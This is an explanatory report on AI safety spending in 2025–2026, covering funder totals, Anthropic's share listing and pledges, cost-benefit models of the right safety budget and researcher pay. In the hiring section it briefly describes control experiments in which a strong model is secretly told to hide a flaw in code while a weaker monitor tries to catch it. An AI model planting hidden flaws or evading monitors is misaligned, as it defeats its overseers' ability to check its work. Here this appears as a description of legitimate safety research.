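# Spending Large Sums on AI Safety: Researchers, Lawyers, Diplomats and Binding Treaties

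## How much is spent on AI safety and how much more is pledged

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research on how to make AI systems behave as intended and test whether they do, and AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements and institutions that direct how people develop and use AI. Some of the technical work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside the labs, much of the money comes from philanthropic foundations and wealthy individuals, who make grants to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. Governments pay for some of the rest, partly through institutes that test models.

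The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated that about $9 million was spent on AI safety worldwide in 2017. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list from a crowdfunding platform for such projects, covers thirteen funders, whose figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total would be about two hundred times the 2017 estimate, although the two counts do not cover quite the same things.

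Growth at that speed raises the problem of absorptive capacity, which is the amount a field can spend in a given period before extra money stops producing worthwhile extra work. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its article *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it is speeding up its spending partly because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same amount in two years.

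### Pledged, committed and paid out

Funders announce money at different stages, which are easy to confuse. A pledge is a statement of intent that a donor can often withdraw. A commitment is a grant that the funder has approved, sometimes for several years of work. Money counts as paid out only once the recipient has received it.

Pledges can far exceed spending. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. It has not said how quickly it will grant the money, Newsday reported. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* gives a nearer target of at least $1 billion over the following year, across all programmes. Manifund cites figures from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy showing that by late September 2026 the foundation had approved over $750 million in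 grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, which is less than 1% of the pledge.

The table sorts the main funders' sums this way. Coefficient Giving's figures are its own, and most of the others come from Manifund's list, which includes some best guesses. A dash marks a stage with no separate figure.

| Funder | Paid out | Committed | Pledged or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | – | $168M in 2024; $351M in 2025 | over $1B in commitments for 2026 |
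| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | nearly $200M by September 2026 | over $750M by September 2026 | $25B, no timetable |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience only | – | – | about $250M for 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | – | over $60M in 2025 | $200M for 2026 |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | – | $30M in 2025 | up to $100M for 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund, Europe and Asia) | – | over $60M mobilised by August 2026 | about $100M for 2026 |
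| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | $34M in 2025; $63M in 2026 | – |
| Lightcone Commons (joint grant rounds) | – | – | about $45M in its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | about $15M in 2025 | about $40M for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences (science foundation) | – | $10M in 2025 | $20M for 2026 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin) | – | – | €50M over three to seven years |
| BlueDot Impact (training and small grants) | $9M, nearly all in 2026 | – | $11M for 2026 |
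| Manifund | $7M in 2026, to 1 November | – | $8M for 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | $1.5M in 2026 | – | $4M for 2026 |

Coefficient Giving's row covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means drawing people into the field and training them. A record $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Some of the largest grants run for several years, including over $70 million across two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million across three for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A billion dollars committed in 2026 would therefore not all pay for work done that year. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher, at $409 million, because it adds up two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general.

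Anyone who adds up the rows will count some dollars twice. Longview mostly advises other donors on grants, and those donors may report the same money. Moskovitz's money reaches the field through Coefficient Giving, but he also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million round in 2026 and offered about $5 million to Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the rest of that round and offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which makes grants of its own.

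Manifund thinks these repeats do not change the overall picture much, and the figures mostly support this. Differences of scope matter at least as much. Macroscopic's $100 million includes animal welfare, and the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme includes biological defence, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The $250 million listed for the foundation is also an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Using $130 million instead and leaving out Longview reduces the 2026 total to about $1.5 billion, so a reasonable range for philanthropic money is $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion. This excludes spending on the frontier labs' own safety teams and the government institutes.

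### The Anthropic listing

Much larger sums may follow, depending on the share prices of the frontier labs. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next wave of money to two stock-market listings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

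Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) had announced a month earlier that 5% of the company's shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. But as Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) pointed out, the company's registration statement, filed eight days later, records that 846.8 million shares had already been transferred and mentions no vote. The stake was worth about $74 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and the board decides what the fund gives away until it approves a governance structure. Anthropic has announced no timetable for that approval.

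About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a scheme under which the company matches the shares they donate, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. The match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. Canelakes cites an estimate from the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares. The pledges, the matching shares and the Public Benefit Fund were together worth $156 billion at a share price of about $95, and $144 billion four days later, when the price was $87.64.

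That total leaves out the pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued this at $112 billion at the listing price. It is the largest single promise but also the weakest, because the registration statement describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

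Lock-up agreements prevent holders from transferring most of these shares for now. In these contracts, insiders promise not to sell for a set period after a listing, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. For most holders the lock-up lasts up to 180 days from 18 November, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Pollard reported that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring. The founders may have to wait up to a year, with a portion eligible for release at around 180 days.

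There are exceptions. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that employees, former employees, consultants and directors other than the founders could sell up to a combined 315 million shares on the first trading day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that these sales were capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. Further batches of 303 million to 353 million restricted shares become available for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, so some donors may be able to give before spring. Another 1.7 billion shares follow after the annual results. MarketWatch's columnist expects the extra supply to lower the share price, which would reduce the value of the gifts as more people become able to make them.

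Even a completed gift may not reach a working charity for a while. Many employees give through donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into one of these accounts now, usually for the tax deduction, and makes grants from it later. The law sets no minimum annual payout for these funds.

### From shares to annual giving

Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the estimate that most of the discussion starts from. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, began with three pools of assets, using valuations from May 2026:

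- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, at a company value of $850 billion, comes to about $220 billion.
- The Anthropic founders' pledges come to about $90 billion, if they own 13% of a $900 billion company and give away 80% of that.
- Anthropic employees' charitable holdings come to about $60 billion.

The total is $370 billion. If the donors want to spend 10% of it each year, they would give $37 billion a year. If both companies doubled in value and the donors aimed for 15%, the figure would approach $100 billion. Ransohoff calls this intended giving, because donors who cannot find enough projects they like will spend less.

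The asset figures are uncertain, though another part of the estimate is weaker. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at $130 billion, which corresponds to a company value of $500 billion and would cut Ransohoff's figure from $37 billion to $28 billion. But the founders' pledges have risen in value since May, and the Public Benefit Fund did not exist then, so both would push the figure up. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* calls 10% a year "not a crazy assumption" but warns that everything depends on the valuations of two volatile companies, so the range of outcomes is much wider than a single number suggests.

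The spending rate makes a bigger difference. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes an objection from Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, that very rich people give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion yields about $4.4 billion a year. Ransohoff argues for 10% because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Ransohoff's rates apply to money already inside a charitable vehicle, as the OpenAI Foundation's stake is, while Allardice's applies to private fortunes, which still include the founders' shares. The early evidence favours the lower figure, though, since the OpenAI Foundation's target of $1 billion in a year is less than 1% of its stake on either valuation. Donors who expect AI to change the world within a few years may well give faster than earlier generations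 did, but so far that is a prediction.

Only part of what the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic give will go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's first big programme was in life sciences, with $100 million of grants, and its second concerned jobs. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba introduced resilience as the next programme. Anthropic gives the labour market as an example of what its Public Benefit Fund might work on, and mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to specific populations. It keeps its safety research inside the company because, it says, that work also has commercial value. It also rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, so they can't fund some AI governance work.

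Individual donors also care about causes other than AI safety. Many people around Anthropic have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, and its followers also support global health and animal welfare. Charities in those fields are already preparing for donations. GiveDirectly has secured investment for a larger supply of mobile phones, which its recipients need in order to receive money. CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a blog series from a global development think tank, urges the same donors to fund highly cost-effective uses such as malaria nets.

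No one knows what share of the money will go to AI safety. If it is a tenth, AI safety would receive $3.7 billion a year on Ransohoff's lower estimate, about twice the whole philanthropic total for 2026. At Allardice's rate, it would receive about $440 million a year, less than half of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit this year.

### Compared with spending on AI development

Both figures are small next to the money going into AI itself. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that Anthropic had already raised $65 billion from private investors in 2026, before its listing. The listing raised another $81.3 billion, bringing the year's total to about $146 billion, some 80 times the most generous count of philanthropic spending on AI safety. The comparison is loose because Anthropic will spend the money over several years, partly on its own safety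 research. It also leaves out every other developer. Even $3.7 billion a year for AI safety would be about a fortieth of what Anthropic raised in 2026.

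## How economists estimate the right size of an AI safety budget

Economists judge the size of a safety budget by cost-benefit analysis, using three numbers: the probability of a catastrophe if nobody spends anything, the value of avoiding it, and how far each extra dollar lowers the probability. Spending should rise until an extra dollar reduces expected losses by only a dollar. Philanthropic spending on AI safety is tiny next to investment in AI, but that alone doesn't show that it is too small. The right budget for AI safety depends heavily on the effect of each extra dollar, which is the number economists know least about.

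### What removing a risk is worth

US government agencies assess safety rules using the value of a statistical life, which they commonly put at $10 million or more. It prices small reductions in the risk of death, not any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Stanford economist Charles I. Jones applied this $10 million figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculated that removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. People could still rationally pay it, because it protects the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years or more, and they could spread the cost over many years.

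A real programme would remove only part of the risk, so its value would be proportionally lower. The table applies Jones's figures to a US population of about 340 million.

| Share of a 1% risk removed | Value per person | Value to the US | Per year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100,000 | $34 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| 10% | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion | $340 billion |
| 1% | $1,000 | $340 billion | $34 billion |
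| 0.1% | $100 | $34 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 0.01% | $10 | $3.4 billion | $340 million |

The probability of catastrophe is uncertain too. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones uses a more conservative baseline of 1% over roughly the next decade. In a 2026 interview with Stanford's business school, Jones said that even a 1% risk justifies action on a large economic scale.

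Most AI disasters would fall far short of extinction. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes scenarios modelled on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This would improve estimates of the damage AI could cause, but not of how much of that damage a safety programme would prevent.

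None of these sums includes people not yet born. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, would add an enormous value for them. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on this value, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

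### Jones's model

Jones built a model to find the best budget. A representative person has income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, a one-time catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to make the following as large as possible:

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × V, where *c* + *x* = *y*

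Here u(*c*) is the wellbeing that consumption brings now, V is the wellbeing of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β discounts the future slightly. At the best level of spending, giving up one more dollar of consumption costs as much wellbeing as the extra safety gains. Jones rearranges this into a formula for *s*, the share of income that should go to safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

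The first term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second, δ, is the risk, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by a year's consumption. If that value is $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01 and the risk is about 1%. Using 0.01 for both gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

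To go beyond this rough figure, Jones needed a curve showing how risk falls with spending:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

The risk starts at δ₀, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. The parameter α sets how quickly spending lowers the risk. It comes from a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on it. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%.

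With these values, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the published result.

| Case | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
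| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2 |
| Catastrophe would come after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Catastrophe would come after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

When spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller, as it is in the 80% case, because the country sooner removes most of the risk it can remove and then has less reason to keep spending.

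Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0% to 2%. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them, the best budget was zero. That happens when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys, or approximately when:

ξ × T × W < 1

T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6, and the country should spend nothing. The best budget would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1%.

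However, the published percentages fail Jones's own value-of-life test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The reason appears to be that the equations count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

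Including the cost of all ten years lowers the left side of the zero-spending condition from 3 to 0.3, so the best budget in the baseline becomes zero. Only one of the twelve cases in the table, the one that counts future people, still justifies any spending, at about 5% of GDP. The rough estimate falls from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $50 billion for the United States.

This correction doesn't show that AI safety is a poor investment. The zero follows from assuming that spending a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk. The rough estimate stays positive because it uses a different guess about effectiveness. Jones has no data to choose between the two guesses, and the first few billion dollars may well reduce risk far more per dollar than a curve drawn for trillions implies.

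### How effective the spending would have to be

The main objection to all such estimates is that nobody has measured how much AI safety spending reduces the risk of catastrophe. There is no series of past AI catastrophes to compare with past spending. Research may produce a better way to detect deception in a model, but it doesn't measure how much safer that makes the world.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study by the US policy institute RAND, surveyed 24 experts over three rounds about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts had limited optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical as the rounds went on. Their answers are more about whether governments could and should adopt the measures than about how much each would reduce the risk. Feasibility still matters to a budget, because money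 spent promoting a law that never passes may buy very little safety.

One reply to this objection is break-even analysis, which calculates how effective a programme would have to be to justify its cost. A RAND report from October 2025 set out this approach for AI risks, exploring what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

RAND then applied the method to a $10 billion national research programme in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026). According to a summary on the public discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the study examined whether such an investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The programme would be large by government standards, given that Fortune (2025) put all federal spending on AI research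 and development at well under $4 billion a year in February 2025.

A one-off cost of $10 billion is about $29 per American. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, which is not necessarily RAND's, $29 is a fair price for removing a 3-in-a-million risk of death. The programme would therefore break even if it lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying by 0.0003 percentage points. If that chance is 1%, the programme would have to reduce it by about one part in 3,400 to break even.

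On Jones's baseline curve, the first $10 billion would fall short of this, removing only about one part in 8,300. A programme that removed one part in 1,000 would be worth more than three times its cost.

The threshold is much higher for smaller disasters. To justify spending $10 billion, the programme would have to lower the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, or of a $100 billion disaster by ten points. If incidents cost $1 billion each, it would have to prevent ten. Unless smaller incidents turn out to be frequent, the case for a very large budget therefore rests mostly on the worst outcomes, whose probability is hardest to estimate.

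The threshold of one part in 3,400 is useful because people can argue about whether it is plausible without agreeing on a precise effect. But it is so low that nearly any sensible programme seems to pass, so the method does little to separate good programmes from mediocre ones. The method also assumes that the programme lowers the risk. Some safety research makes models more capable as well as safer, and could bring dangerous systems sooner.

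### What a country could spend well this year

A budget can also pass the break-even test even if most of it is wasted. Suppose the first $2 billion of a $10 billion programme removes one part in 1,000 of a 1% risk, and the other $8 billion achieves nothing. On Jones's valuation, the programme is still worth $34 billion, more than three times its cost, but spending only the first $2 billion would have produced the same benefit. A funder setting a budget therefore needs to know what the last billion would achieve rather than the average across all ten.

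How much of the budget to spend right away depends partly on how much money the field can use well. Jones's model treats the decade as a single period, so it doesn't account for whether there are enough researchers to spend the money in the first year. The United States might have good reason to spend $340 billion over ten years if that could remove 1% of the risk, but have far less than $34 billion of good projects ready now.

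A funder in that position can save the rest or spend it on training people and building organisations that can use more money later. But Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models safety research as a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger, so delaying research shortens the time it protects people. On that view, the best annual budget grows as fast as the field can use the money well, up to what the risk reduction is worth.

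### Fixed shares of GDP or AI budgets

Because the full calculation is so uncertain, some people prefer a simple target. Jones's main suggestion is to spend at least 1% of GDP a year. For the United States that would be about $290 billion, roughly 150 times the highest estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026. Jones supports the target with the model and with the example of Covid-19, when the country gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That shows people will accept large losses to avoid death, but Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The model also only weakly supports 1% once the cost includes every year of spending.

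Other targets are shares of what companies spend on AI. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The dollar amount depends on which spending is counted. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, put private US investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024. A third of that would be about $36 billion, though investment also pays for things other than research. Investment has grown quickly since then, and a third of what Anthropic alone raised in 2026 would be about $49 billion.

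Some commitments are in compute, the chips and computing time that AI work uses. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. That amount was fixed, so if the company's compute grew tenfold, the pledge would be 2% of the new total. Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week of 2026, according to figures Gan cites. Because much of a company's compute serves customers, 6% of its research compute is less than 6% of its total compute.

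*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the government could require companies to reserve some percentage of their compute for safety research and some for customers. Safety spending would then rise with the companies' budgets, and the companies creating the risk would pay for reducing it. A regulator could measure how much compute a company uses, but would find it harder to tell whether a project is safety research or capability research labelled as safety.

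Gan's model gives some support for a share well above today's, though not for a third in particular. It covers an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Safety research starts with 5% of compute, and customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received to free up more for it. If safety's share were constant throughout the period, this would raise it to almost 15%. Using more of that compute early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

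These results have the same weakness as Jones's, because they rest on opinion rather than measurement. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Returns also diminish quickly in the model, since doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

IFP, an innovation policy think tank, proposes a trigger instead of a permanent share. The government would define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to move resources away from that research only once it passes a threshold. Those resources could go to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies would avoid paying for precautions against a danger that never appears, but safety research would start later, and in Gan's model it is most valuable when it starts early.

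## Hiring top technical researchers

The most direct way to spend an AI safety budget is to hire more technical safety researchers. But there are few of them, and AI companies compete to hire them. A funder can therefore spend much more on research without getting much more of it.

### What the researchers do and how many there are

Much of the work is experimental. Redwood Research studies AI control, safeguards meant to hold even if a model is trying to get around them. In a typical experiment, the researchers give a strong model a programming task and a secret instruction to hide a flaw in the code. They measure how often a weaker but more trusted model catches the flaw, then change the safeguard and try again.

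Other researchers attack systems to find their weaknesses. Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, helped expose a serious flaw in a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its very good average performance had hidden the fact that it loses to a simple strategy an amateur can learn.

Some of the work is closer to mathematics. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, helped invent a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human who couldn't answer it alone. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, and theorists try to prove when debate would work. Resolution points out that debate is useless if the safe outcome exists in theory but training never reaches it in practice.

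Frontier labs also employ people who build safety research into products. They have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research, which runs a large training programme for safety researchers, found that nobody can learn this work outside the labs, and that the labs mostly fill these jobs with their existing engineers. Philanthropic money therefore mostly pays for research.

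*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the latest full count, found the equivalent of 604 people working full time on technical AI safety at 67 organisations, compared with an estimated 300 or so in 2022. It also found about 500 people working on governance and other non-technical subjects.

These figures are rough. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made a guess for each organisation. The guesses for the frontier labs look low, at 40 people for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, and the count mostly leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time. But the total includes staff at training programmes and shared offices, many of whom don't do research. One reader noticed that the new edition had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200.

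The number of researchers has grown by about 21% a year. If that continued, there would be about 750 in late 2026, or as many as 1,500 if the reader is right. Meanwhile, philanthropic funding for AI safety is expected to more than triple between 2025 and 2026.

### What they earn

Universities and governments pay the least. The US National Institutes of Health, whose pay scale many universities follow, set the minimum for a new postdoctoral researcher at about $62,000 in 2025. Professors earn much more. The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has advertised research jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, or roughly $85,000 to $195,000.

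Nonprofits pay more, though few publish their salaries. Manifund lists two engineering jobs paying $250,000 to $350,000 at Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs grant rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer but won't match the shares frontier labs give their staff.

Those shares make up most of the difference. OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). Hale reported in November that Anthropic's staff cost the company over $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year (*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, 2026). These averages cover all employees, so a safety researcher's pay may be quite different. For comparison, the median Meta employee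 received $417,400 in 2024 (Gerut, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*, 2025).

Anthropic's listing produced much bigger sums. The company's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in shares, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, but the shares are very unevenly spread. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

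This wealth built up over several years, and someone joining now shouldn't expect the same. Still, it helps show how much of the labs' pay a philanthropic budget could match. Paying 750 researchers $1.2 million a year would cost $900 million, about half of the highest estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026. Giving each of them $44 million would cost $33 billion.

The listing could also make some people easier to hire. An employee with $40 million in shares can afford to take a nonprofit salary, and Coefficient Giving thinks many lab employees could do more good by starting their own projects. But employees who leave early usually lose shares they have not yet earned, and the labs can pay them more to stay. OpenAI has given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

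### The nine-figure offers of 2025

The most famous pay offers in AI came from Meta in the summer of 2025. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay.

Altman was trying to keep those staff, and people at Meta disputed the claim. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta that month, called it "fake news" in his own case, Gerut reported. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told a company meeting that Altman was "just being dishonest", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. But *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report that Bosworth told staff some new hires had received offers of $100 million in total pay, not in signing bonuses.

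Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, agreed to a package worth $200 million over several years. Meta first offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* reported that Deitke rejected that offer and later accepted up to $250 million. Fortune (2025) put the top packages at over $300 million across four years.

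There is good evidence that Meta offered a few people nine-figure packages spread over several years. Several news organisations reported the offers, and a Meta executive reportedly acknowledged some of them. The evidence for $100 million signing bonuses is weak, since it comes mainly from a competitor. Meta was hiring these people to build more capable AI, so a safety funder may have to bid against such offers, but they don't indicate what safety researchers normally earn.

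### The full cost of one researcher

Salary is only part of the cost of employing a researcher. The estimate below is for a nonprofit that pays well and is based in an expensive city. The salary is the middle of the range for the engineering jobs on Manifund's list, and the other items are assumptions that readers can change.

| Item | Cost per researcher per year |
|---|---|
| Salary | $300,000 |
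| Payroll taxes, health insurance and pension, at 20% of salary | $60,000 |
| Office, equipment and travel | $40,000 |
| Support staff, one for every three researchers, at $150,000 each | $50,000 |
| Total | $450,000 |

Compute would be an additional expense and could cost more than everything else combined. Excluding compute, $1 billion a year would pay for about 2,200 researchers, well above even the higher estimate of how many exist. Deitke's package, at up to $62.5 million a year, would pay for about 140 researchers.

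### What recent grants bought

Recent large grants give another way to estimate the cost. The table's 2025 staffing figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, except FAR.AI's, which comes from FAR.AI itself. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Grant | Length | Staff | Implied spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, $160M | – | aims for 40 to 80 | $2M to $4M in total |
| Redwood Research, over $70M | two years | about 10 in 2025 | $3.5M a year if it did not grow |
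| Epoch AI, $68M | three years | about 25 in 2025, tripling its capacity | $300,000 a year with 75 staff |
| FAR.AI, over $30M | – | from 15 to more than 30 researchers | up to $1M in total |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, $10M | – | – | – |

Resolution's grant consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how well its hiring goes and how much compute it needs. Making part of the money depend on hiring is a sensible precaution because the people may not be available. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years of its launch. If the whole grant covered three years at that size, it would provide between $670,000 and $1.3 million per person per year. That is much more than $450,000, largely because Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that do research. It will also give a small part of the money to other groups.

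Redwood's grant is worth at least $35 million a year. At $450,000 per person, that would pay for nearly 80 people, about eight times as many as Redwood had in the 2025 count. The real number will probably be lower, because Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its grantees to ask for more compute and higher salaries.

Epoch looks much cheaper, but it mainly measures AI progress rather than testing ways to make AI safe. The table assumes that tripling its capacity means tripling its staff, and that Coefficient Giving is its only funder. Any other income would raise the figure.

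FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. Over two years, that would be about $500,000 per researcher per year, close to the estimate above. But not all of it pays for researchers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also lists a new team on technical questions in governance, training for more than 20 fellows a year, and a third annual workshop.

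Tsimerman, who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wants to encourage other top mathematicians to work on AI safety. His institute's initial $10 million would fund about 22 ordinary researchers for a year, but fewer top mathematicians if they expect higher pay.

### Why more money can raise pay without raising output

If only ten people can do a job and two funders want all of them, the funders will bid up their pay, but there will still be only ten people. In practice, supply is rarely completely fixed, but it can grow slowly because training a scientist takes years.

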